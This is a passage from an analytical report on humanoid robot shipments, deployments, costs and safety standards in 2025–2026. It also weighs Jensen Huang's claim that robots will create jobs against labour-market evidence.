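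| Period | Research firm | World total | AgiBot | Unitree | UBTech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Omdia | about 13,000 | 5,168 | 4,200 | 1,000 |
| 2025 | Counterpoint | 16,000 | – | – | – |
| 2025 | IDC | over 18,000 | about 5,200 | – | – |
| First half of 2026 | Smart Analytics Global | about 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | – |
| First half of 2026 | Counterpoint | over 22,000 | 9,700 | over 7,000 | about 970 |
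| First half of 2026 | IDC | nearly 25,000 | over 8,600 | about 5,000 | – |

Humanoid sales totals depend heavily on how small a robot can be and still count. UBTech sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026 but 16,123 humanoids of all kinds, according to Gasgoo's *UBTech Reports 1.27 Billion Yuan in First-Half Revenue* (2026). The larger number is nearly three-quarters of Counterpoint's worldwide total, so Counterpoint must have left out most of those robots. UBTech calls a robot full-size if it is over 160 cm tall and is neither a toy nor remote-controlled, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026). AgiBot also sells mostly smaller robots. CGTN reported that only about 1,300 of the 5,200 that IDC credited to it in 2025 were full-size.

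Sources also differ on whether they count wheeled robots as humanoids. Unitree excludes two-armed wheeled robots from its total, according to Xinhua's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026), while Counterpoint's ranking includes Galbot, whose industrial model has wheels.

The research firms can also be wrong. In January 2026 Unitree (2026) announced that it had shipped over 5,500 humanoids in 2025, about 30% more than Omdia estimated. That would put it ahead of AgiBot, which both Omdia and IDC ranked first. Unitree's prospectus gives a total of 5,632 humanoids for 2023 to 2025, so it sold hardly any before 2025.

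Some of the larger numbers in the news are production totals rather than sales. Unitree had built about 18,000 humanoids by August, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date*, and AgiBot had built 20,000 by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Both totals include earlier years.

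In the most recent count, published on 4 December, Counterpoint found that more than 16,000 humanoid robots were shipped in the third quarter. AgiBot accounted for 28.8% of them, Unitree for 26.1% and UBTech for 19.8%, according to ПРАЙМ's *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026). Adding these to Counterpoint's first-half figures gives nine-month totals of about 14,300 robots for AgiBot, 11,200 for Unitree and 4,100 for UBTech.

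### Who bought them

Counterpoint found that entertainment, performance, data production and research together took over 60% of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026. "Data production" means using robots to record training material for other robots. Service and guidance took about 19%. Manufacturing took 13% and warehousing and logistics 5%, which together come to about 4,000 humanoids in six months.

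IDC's figures are similar. Koetsier reported that labs, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres took about 69% of shipments, down from 83.8% a year earlier. Because the whole market also grew fast, shipments to all other buyers rose about tenfold, from roughly 760 humanoids in the first half of 2025 to 7,700 in the first half of 2026.

Smart Analytics Global seems to contradict both firms, since it put industrial and commercial uses at over 70%. The most likely explanation is that "commercial" includes shows. AgiBot's small X2 is popular with Chinese companies that rent out robots for performances, which one firm could count as entertainment and another as commercial use. A dancing robot earns money because people come to see a robot, so its bookings are poor evidence that robots can do a person's work.

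Unitree depends even more on research and education customers, who brought in 73.6% of its humanoid revenue, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*. These customers often want a robot because it can't do much yet and they hope to teach it more.

Counterpoint expected this to change quickly. It forecast that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would account for 72% of humanoid installations in 2027. For that to happen, manufacturing and logistics would have to quadruple their share in about a year. In August the firm wrote more cautiously that service and industrial work would overtake entertainment and research within five years. ПРАЙМ reported that the growth in the third quarter came partly from shops, theme parks and public transport.

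### Humanoids in factories and warehouses

Few companies publish what their working robots produce, but Figure has given one of the fullest accounts. In November 2025 it reported that its Figure 02 robots had spent 11 months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. They took sheet-metal parts from a rack and placed them on a fixture, where conventional robot arms welded them. Over 1,250 hours, the Figure robots loaded more than 90,000 parts for more than 30,000 cars.

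That averages 72 parts an hour, or one car's three parts every 150 seconds. Figure's target for the full cycle was 84 seconds, so the robots averaged about 56% of the target rate. They may have worked faster than that and spent some of the hours waiting for the line. Months of real, repetitive work are much better evidence than a demonstration, but 1,250 hours is only about 31 weeks of full-time work for one person.

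Agility's two-legged robot Digit carries plastic containers, called totes, at a warehouse near Atlanta run by the logistics company GXO. In November 2025, Agility announced that Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes there. GXO had signed up for commercial use in June 2024, so that is an average of about 275 totes per weekday if the robots worked throughout. A person moving one every 20 seconds would move that many in about an hour and a half. Digit may be capable of more, since the site may not have needed more totes moved.

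UBTech gave the most direct comparison with people. Its chief brand officer, Michael Tam, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the Walker S2 was 30% to 50% as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and checking quality. UBTech has little reason to understate its own product's performance, so 50% is probably a fair upper limit for that model at the time.

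UBTech's full-size humanoids brought in 590 million yuan in the first half of 2026, only 21 million of it from education. The rest did not necessarily come from factories, because centres that collect training data placed several of the large orders UBTech announced in late 2025.

Other Chinese deployments were spreading, though the examples here include no output figures. Counterpoint Research reported that AgiBot had installed groups of its G2 robots on production lines with Longcheer, which makes consumer electronics, and Joyson, which makes car parts. Galbot tested robots on battery lines at CATL in March and supplied them to automated pharmacies.

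IDC described most industrial humanoid projects in 2025 as demonstration lines and tests of whether the idea worked. It put that market at about 2.1 billion yuan. Conventional industrial robots with newer AI brought in more, 3.6 billion yuan, and were already loading machines, polishing and assembling parts.

Boston Dynamics, which Hyundai controls, unveiled the production version of Atlas at the same CES where Huang made his forecast. The company said that all of its 2026 output would go to Hyundai's robot training centre and Google DeepMind. A training centre is a sensible first customer, but robots there don't have to keep up with a production line. Hyundai planned to start using Atlas to sort parts at its car plant in Georgia in 2028, which fits Playter's dates, and to move on to assembly by 2030.

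Tesla was at an even earlier stage. Elon Musk told investors in January 2026 that Optimus wasn't yet doing a material amount of work in Tesla's factories. 第一财经 reported that in July he called the increase in production the hardest ever, and that the first robots were to go to an "Optimus Academy" to collect training data.

### Targets for 2026

Unitree planned to ship up to 20,000 humanoids in 2026, according to eWeek's *China’s Unitree Aims to Ship 20,000 Humanoid Robots in 2026* (2026). By Counterpoint's count, it needed to ship about 8,800 in the fourth quarter to reach 20,000, twice as many as in the third. If it only matched its third quarter, it would finish the year at around 15,400, short of 20,000 but still nearly three times its 2025 total.

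The table compares the makers' plans with Counterpoint's counts. The American companies never reached Counterpoint's top five in 2026, so the table gives only upper limits for them. The fifth-placed maker shipped 650 humanoids in the first half and about 800 in the third quarter, so a company outside the top five in both periods can have shipped at most about 1,450.

| Maker | Plan | Shipped by the end of September 2026 |
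|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | Over 10 billion yuan of revenue by 2027 | About 14,300 |
| Unitree | Up to 20,000 humanoids in 2026 | About 11,200 |
| UBTech | 5,000 of its Walker S series in 2026 | About 4,100, perhaps including other models |
| Tesla | About 50,000 in 2026, as Musk told staff in March 2025 | Under 1,450 |
| Figure | A factory able to make up to 12,000 a year | Under 1,450 |
| Agility | A factory able to make up to 10,000 a year | Under 1,450 |
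| Boston Dynamics | All 2026 output to Hyundai and Google DeepMind | Under 1,450 |

UBTech raised its sales target during the year from between 2,000 and 3,000 robots, and needed to sell over 4,000 Walker S robots in the second half to meet the new one. It shipped about 3,200 robots in the third quarter. That would be excellent progress if they were all Walker S robots, but some may have been U1s, the home robot UBTech launched in June.

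Tesla missed by far the most, and even its 2025 total is uncertain. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reported that Counterpoint gave Tesla nearly 5% of that year's installations, or almost 800 robots. Omdia put Tesla, Figure and Agility at 150 to 500 each, according to Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026). A count that includes robots in Tesla's own buildings will be higher than a count of sales alone, and Counterpoint may treat those robots differently from year to year.

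AgiBot's target of 10 billion yuan in annual revenue is also ambitious. The company took in close to 2 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, Global Times reported, compared with 1.05 billion in all of 2025. That is a pace of about 4 billion a year. AgiBot could reach the target if it keeps growing this fast, but sales of dancing robots would count toward it as much as sales of factory robots.

### Robots for the home

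1X opened orders for its humanoid robot NEO in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month, and promised the first deliveries to American homes in 2026. 1X said the robot could open doors, fetch things and switch off lights by itself. For a chore NEO hasn't been trained to do, the owner can book a 1X employee to operate it remotely, and 1X uses the recording as training data.

Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried NEO before the launch. NEO took about a minute to fetch a bottle of water from a nearby fridge and five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. A person was steering it the whole time, and it still took perhaps 20 times as long as someone using their own hands, so its slowness wasn't due only to its AI.

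Remote help may be a reasonable deal for a buyer who can't do the chores. At $499 a month, the robot costs about $17 a day, much less than a cleaner who comes daily. But 1X pays for the operators' time, so it will lose money unless it keeps the number of sessions low. The owner also has to let a stranger look around the house through the robot's cameras, although owners can block off rooms and blur people.

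Counterpoint's rankings imply that 1X, like the other American makers, shipped fewer than about 1,450 humanoids by the end of September. NEO could therefore have reached some homes in 2026, but not many.

UBTech's U1 attracted far more interest, with over 13,361 orders by the time of the company's half-year results, though these orders are not deliveries. The U1 is also a different sort of product, with a 33-axis system of artificial tendons for facial expressions and an AI model designed for emotional conversation. It doesn't do housework, but it could be good company, which some owners may value more.

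Cheaper humanoids were also on sale. Koetsier reviewed a $3,555 model and called it "Slow, Basic, Cheap" in the headline. The average price reported by IDC fell from about $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year, and Unitree's fell from $85,000 in 2023 to $25,000 in 2025. By 2026, a family that could afford a car could afford a humanoid, so the main obstacle to home use was no longer price but finding enough for the robot to do.

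### What an hour of robot work costs

UBTech is the best company for a cost comparison because it has published both its sales and an estimate of its robot's productivity. KrASIA (2026) put UBTech's revenue from full-size humanoids at $87.6 million for the first half of 2026. That is about $95,000 for each of 921 robots, including some services.

Suppose that the robot lasts three years and that upkeep costs a tenth of its price each year. Neither number comes from UBTech. The yearly cost is then

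95,000 ÷ 3 + 9,500 ≈ $41,200

which is less than half of what Huang guessed a year's rental would cost. To compare the robot with a worker, divide its hourly cost by its output relative to a person. Tam's 30% and 50% give the range.

| Robot's working year | Cost per robot hour | Cost of one person's hourly output, at 30% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours, one shift | $21 | $69 | $41 |
| 5,000 hours, 20 hours a day | $8 | $27 | $16 |

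American private employers paid about $46 an hour in wages and benefits in 2025, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. If the robot works one shift a day, it costs slightly less than a person for the same output when it works at 50% of a person's rate, and much more at 30%. If it works 20 hours a day, it costs less at both rates. Long days are at least plausible, since the Walker S2 can change its own battery.

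But most of UBTech's customers are in China, where factory labour is far cheaper. If a worker there costs $8 an hour, the robot costs more than a person for the same work in every case in the table. Even running 20 hours a day, it would have to work slightly faster than a person to break even.

Supervision would also weaken the American case. If one person at $46 an hour looks after ten robots, each robot hour costs $4.60 more. On one shift at 50% output, the total rises from $41 to about $50, which is more than the worker costs. The calculation also leaves out the cost of rearranging the factory.

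A $30,000 robot would change the result, because on the same assumptions it would cost $6.50 an hour on one shift and break even in China at about 81% of a person's output. But most robots at that price are small machines for research and shows.

So a buyer in a high-wage country could already have a sensible reason to use a slow humanoid. That supports the in-service reading, but the robot is still too slow to satisfy it. DYNA's napkin-folding robot, which isn't a humanoid, came closer.

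### Keeping people out of the way

Most humanoid robots have to work where people can't get near them, although their makers often say they fit into workplaces built for people. GXO's Digits worked in a separate area of the warehouse, largely because a two-legged robot can fall over when it stops.

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. It gives a factory several ways to protect people:

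1. Put the robot behind a fence and stop it when someone opens the gate.
2. Use sensors to slow or stop the robot as a person approaches.
3. Limit the robot's speed and force so that a collision won't cause injury.

All of these work well with an arm bolted to the floor. In an emergency, the system cuts power to the motors, and brakes hold the arm in place. A humanoid needs its motors to stay upright, so cutting the power may make it fall on the person the stop is meant to protect.

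A robot's fall can be serious. A 70 kg robot whose centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor can release about 620 joules when it falls (70 × 9.8 × 0.9), as much as a 10 kg weight dropped from just over six metres. NEO weighs only about 30 kg and has a soft covering, so it is better suited to a living room, but it could still hurt someone if it fell on the stairs.

The robot could sit or kneel before switching off, but that takes time. Safety engineers usually assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. If the robot needs 0.2 seconds to notice someone and 1.5 seconds to get down safely, the person covers

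1.6 × (0.2 + 1.5) ≈ 2.7 m

in the meantime. The robot would have to start stopping whenever anyone came within about three metres, and would spend much of its day kneeling in a busy aisle. That reduces its output even if it never hurts anybody. Limiting force doesn't solve the problem either, because gravity causes the fall.

A wheeled base avoids most of this. If it is wide and heavy enough, the robot stays upright without power, so ordinary safety methods work again. This is a strong practical reason to use the wheeled robots that some research firms count as humanoids and others don't.

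An ISO working group has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must balance actively, whether on legs or wheels. The draft was at an early stage in 2025, and ISO standards usually take about three years from proposal to publication, which suggests publication around 2028. Until then, a factory can still use a balancing robot near people if it carries out its own risk assessment and convinces its insurers and safety inspectors, but for most factories it is much easier to fence the robot off.

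## The claim that robots will create jobs

Jensen Huang said that "having robots will create jobs", eNCA reported. He made the claim in the same question session at CES in which he predicted human-level robots "this year". He called robots "AI immigrants" because he thought they would fill jobs that people no longer wanted.

His argument has four premises:

1. The world is short of tens of millions of workers.
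2. Robots will do work that people have decided not to do.
3. The economy will then produce more.
4. When the economy grows, companies hire more people.

Huang repeated the argument at an event in San Jose later in 2026, where he said, "We are tens of millions of manufacturing workers short" (People Matters, *Nvidia CEO says AI will create jobs as companies grow and automate*, 2026).

### Where the shortage figure comes from

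No report of the CES session gives a source for "tens of millions". Huang gave a more exact figure in March 2025, when Benzinga quoted him as saying that the world would be "at least 50 million workers short" by the end of the decade. BBC's *Will the world really be 50 million workers short by 2030?* (2025) names Rajiv Gupta of Boston Consulting Group (BCG) as the likely source. BCG projected a shortage of 45 to 50 million by 2030, according to People Matters' *Global labour shortage may create 50 million jobs; India ready to respond*. So in 2026 Huang was probably describing a projection for 2030 as an existing shortage.

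Other estimates of the labour shortage vary widely. Automotive Dive cited an estimate of about 85 million alongside Huang's 50 million. IANS's *Global labour shortage by 2047 to create opportunity for India’s young workforce* reports a longer-term projection from BCG, and World Employment Confederation's *The missing workforce* collects figures for individual countries. The confederation represents recruitment and staffing firms, which benefit when employers worry about shortages.

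| Place | Estimated shortage | When |
|---|---|---|
| World, BCG | 45–50 million | 2030 |
| Advanced economies, BCG | 200–250 million | 2047 |
| Japan | 11 million | 2040 |
| China | 11.8 million | Each year |
| United States | 2.4 million vacancies left if every unemployed person took a job | Undated |

None of these figures shows that the world as a whole is running out of workers. The International Labour Organization put global unemployment at more than 180 million in 2024, over three times Huang's 50 million. The United Nations expects the world's working-age population to keep growing for decades.

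The decline is real in some countries. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) cites official statistics showing that 29.3% of people in Japan were 65 or older in 2024. It also cites an OECD projection that as many as 14 of 36 member countries will have shrinking populations by 2060.

Gupta presented the shortage as an opportunity for Indian workers. IANS reported that India adds 10 to 12 million people to its eligible workforce every year, so India alone could supply 50 million in four or five years. Immigrants could therefore fill much of the gap if rich countries admitted them and they had the right skills. Huang's first premise, that there is a labor shortage, is true of some countries and occupations but not of the world as a whole.

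### Work people have decided not to do

People may refuse a job only because it pays too little. An employer who can't find anyone at $15 an hour might find plenty of applicants at $25, and a shortage would normally push wages up until enough people applied.

Eggleston and colleagues report that care work in Japan, for example, had about twice as many job offers per applicant as the country's labour market overall. Yet care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, only 7% more than the average minimum wage of 902 yen. The government sets the prices of publicly covered care, so a nursing home can't raise its fees to pay people more. The shortage is also due to the work being physically hard. In a government survey, 14.3% of people who had left care jobs gave lower back pain as a reason.

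In March 2025, Huang said that employers would happily pay each of the 50 million missing workers $50,000 a year, but would probably have to spend that much a year on robots instead, Benzinga reported. If anyone in the world could apply, few employers would struggle to fill an unskilled job at that wage. At $50,000 a year each, 50 million robots would bring in $2.5 trillion a year, which may be why he thought robotics could become the largest industry of all.

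Higher pay wouldn't solve every shortage. A nursing home that raises wages may just attract workers from a shop or a hospital, and an ageing country could still have too few people overall. But if robots spare employers from raising wages, some of the benefit comes at the expense of low-paid workers. *How exposed is work to robotics?* scores the exposure of American occupations on a scale where zero is average. Exposure falls from +0.23 in the lowest-paid group to −0.65 in the highest-paid, and from +0.85 in the jobs requiring the least education to −1.22 in those requiring the most.

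Filling 50 million jobs would also require many more robots. Factories worldwide installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). At that rate, with one robot per missing worker, it would take about 92 years.

### From more output to more jobs

"When the economy grows, we hire more people," Huang said. That is usually true, but robots also change how many people a company needs for a given amount of output:

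jobs = output × workers needed per unit of output

If robots reduce the workers needed per unit of output by a share s, output must grow by s/(1 − s) to keep the same number of jobs. A 20% reduction requires 25% more output, and a 50% reduction requires output to double. Cheaper goods leave customers with more money to spend on other things, so some of the new jobs can be in other industries.

The argument is strongest when a shortage of workers keeps a business from expanding. For example, a factory might be unable to open a second shift because it can't find ten packers. If robots do the packing, the factory can open the shift and hire 40 machine operators without anyone losing a job. But employers could also use the same robots to replace packers they already have.

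### What earlier robots did to employment

The best evidence comes from conventional industrial robots and simple service robots, which have much narrower abilities than the robots Huang was predicting.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. They estimated each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries, and used robot adoption in Europe to separate the effect of the technology from local economic conditions. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* reports their finding that one additional robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people with jobs by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points and wages by 0.25% to 0.5%. If 60% of adults work, there are about 1,670 adults per thousand workers, so each robot eliminated roughly three to six jobs.

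That is strong evidence against Huang's claim, but the result may not hold for later years. Eggleston and colleagues cite a study by Chung and Lee that used the same approach and found that the local effect eventually became positive.

The literature review in *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) reports mixed results in Europe too. In Germany, robots eliminated manufacturing jobs, but growth in business services made up for the loss. In France and Spain, companies that bought robots expanded by taking business from their competitors. This is a problem for Huang's fourth premise, because a growing company may hire people while its rivals lay off just as many.

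*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* warns that a stable total number of jobs can hide an occupation closing to young people. It also uses evidence from Japan to argue against assuming that every robot eliminates a fixed number of jobs, since the effect on employment depends on demand, exports and how quickly production expands.

### Nursing homes in Japan

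Japanese nursing homes are close to the situation Huang described, with an ageing population, too few workers and a job that hurts people's backs. Eggleston and colleagues studied 857 of them using survey data from 2017, when 26% had at least one robot. The most common kind monitored residents and alerted staff when someone fell or got out of bed. Others helped staff lift people or helped residents move around.

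Homes that buy robots may differ from other homes in many ways, so the researchers used a natural experiment:

1. Some prefectures, Japan's regional governments, planned to subsidize more robots per nursing home than others did.
2. Homes in the more generous prefectures were more likely to have robots.
3. The researchers compared staffing across prefectures, controlling for factors such as population, unemployment and the type of home.
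4. They attributed the remaining difference linked to the subsidies to the robots. This is valid only if the subsidies affected staffing in no other way.

By this method, homes with robots had 28% more care workers and 39% more nurses, and their managers were less likely to report trouble keeping staff. All the growth was in "non-regular" staff, who have flexible contracts and fewer benefits and often work part-time.

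The estimate looks too large to take literally. The average home had 42 care workers, so 28% more means about 12 extra people. It's hard to see how a home could have paid them all, since the usual subsidy was at most about $1,000 per robot and revenue growth didn't change significantly. The survey counted people, not hours, so many of the extra workers may have worked only a few hours. Some may have replaced regular employees, whose estimated number fell, though that fall could be due to chance. In a simpler comparison, without the natural experiment, homes with robots had only 3% to 8% more staff.

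The title of Shorenstein APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, a summary from the Stanford centre behind the research, therefore goes further than the evidence allows. But a second study points in the same direction. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, by Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, followed homes over time and found that employment and staff retention rose with robot adoption. Staff also restrained residents less often, and fewer residents had pressure sores. However, a Cato Institute research brief reports more falls in homes with robots that help residents move.

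These studies support Huang's conclusion more than his reasoning. Long-term nursing homes were already about 97% full on average, so they had little room to add jobs by growing. The robots seem to have helped mainly by making the work easier. In a separate survey of more than 700 managers, 87.6% agreed that non-wearable lifting robots reduced the physical burden on staff. Such robots may help care workers with sore backs stay in the job, but they can't replace workers who leave.

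### Hinton's objection and the layoff counts

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told the Financial Times in September 2025 that rich people would use AI to replace workers, causing mass unemployment and a huge rise in profits. This is an objection to Huang's fourth premise, because owners can keep the gains from growth instead of hiring.

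Hinton was talking about AI in general. Earlier that year he had suggested plumbing as a career because he thought AI would take a long time to match people at physical manipulation, so his pessimism about jobs doesn't depend on robots. Neither does that of Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Quartz's *Nvidia’s CEO says AI won’t take your job* reports that he warned of a "massacre" of white-collar jobs in fields such as law and accounting.

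The layoff counts that people often cite against Huang also concern software more than robots. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, records the reasons American employers give when they announce cuts. Employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21% of the total, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). That was 160% more than in the same months of 2025. The monthly count varies widely and rose from 1,265 in October to 20,992 in November.

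In May, the worst month, technology was the main industry citing AI, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026). In November, more of the cuts came from insurers, which have little use for robots, and from makers of consumer products. The most relevant case is Procter & Gamble, which gave AI as one reason for a plan to cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply jobs by 2030. Those jobs presumably include many in factories. Warehouses already use many robots, but warehousing companies announced 77% fewer cuts than a year earlier (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026).

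An employer may blame AI for job cuts that weak sales caused, because AI can sound better to investors. The numbers are also small relative to the American economy, where employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. Elena Magrini, an economist at the data firm Lightcast, said the labour data didn't show AI replacing workers en masse (quoted in Human Resources Director, *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026).

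The wider figures don't settle the dispute either. Announced cuts for all reasons fell 41% from 2025, but much of that drop reflects the end of the previous year's huge government cuts. Excluding government, cuts fell by about a quarter. Employers shed 6,000 jobs in November when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Only about 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses worldwide in the first half of the year, so they can't have had much effect on these numbers in either direction.

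### Could both of Huang's claims be true?

Robots could create jobs even if Huang's date is wrong. A bed monitor is nowhere near human level, but it may have helped nursing homes keep their staff. Capable robots could also arrive when he predicted without creating jobs, if employers used them mainly to replace people. If his forecast means only that robots will match people at a single skill, the two claims are almost unrelated, since a robot that can outrun a person has little effect on employment.

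If "human-level" means able to do most physical tasks, Huang's forecast conflicts with his claim that robots will create jobs. The claim assumes that a growing company will hire people, but if a robot could do those tasks as quickly and reliably as a person, and for less money, the company would get another robot instead. People would still have jobs that robots couldn't do, or that customers preferred a person to do, but growth alone would no longer create much physical work for them.

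Huang said at CES that many jobs "won't be replaced by AI for a very long time", as Tom's Hardware reported. In September he still argued that AI would create more jobs than it eliminated, including for people who want to "make things with their hands" (Fore, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AI will create ‘hundreds of thousands’*). But people will get those jobs only as long as robots can't do them equally well for less money, so his promise to skilled workers is easier to believe if human-level robots are still some years away.
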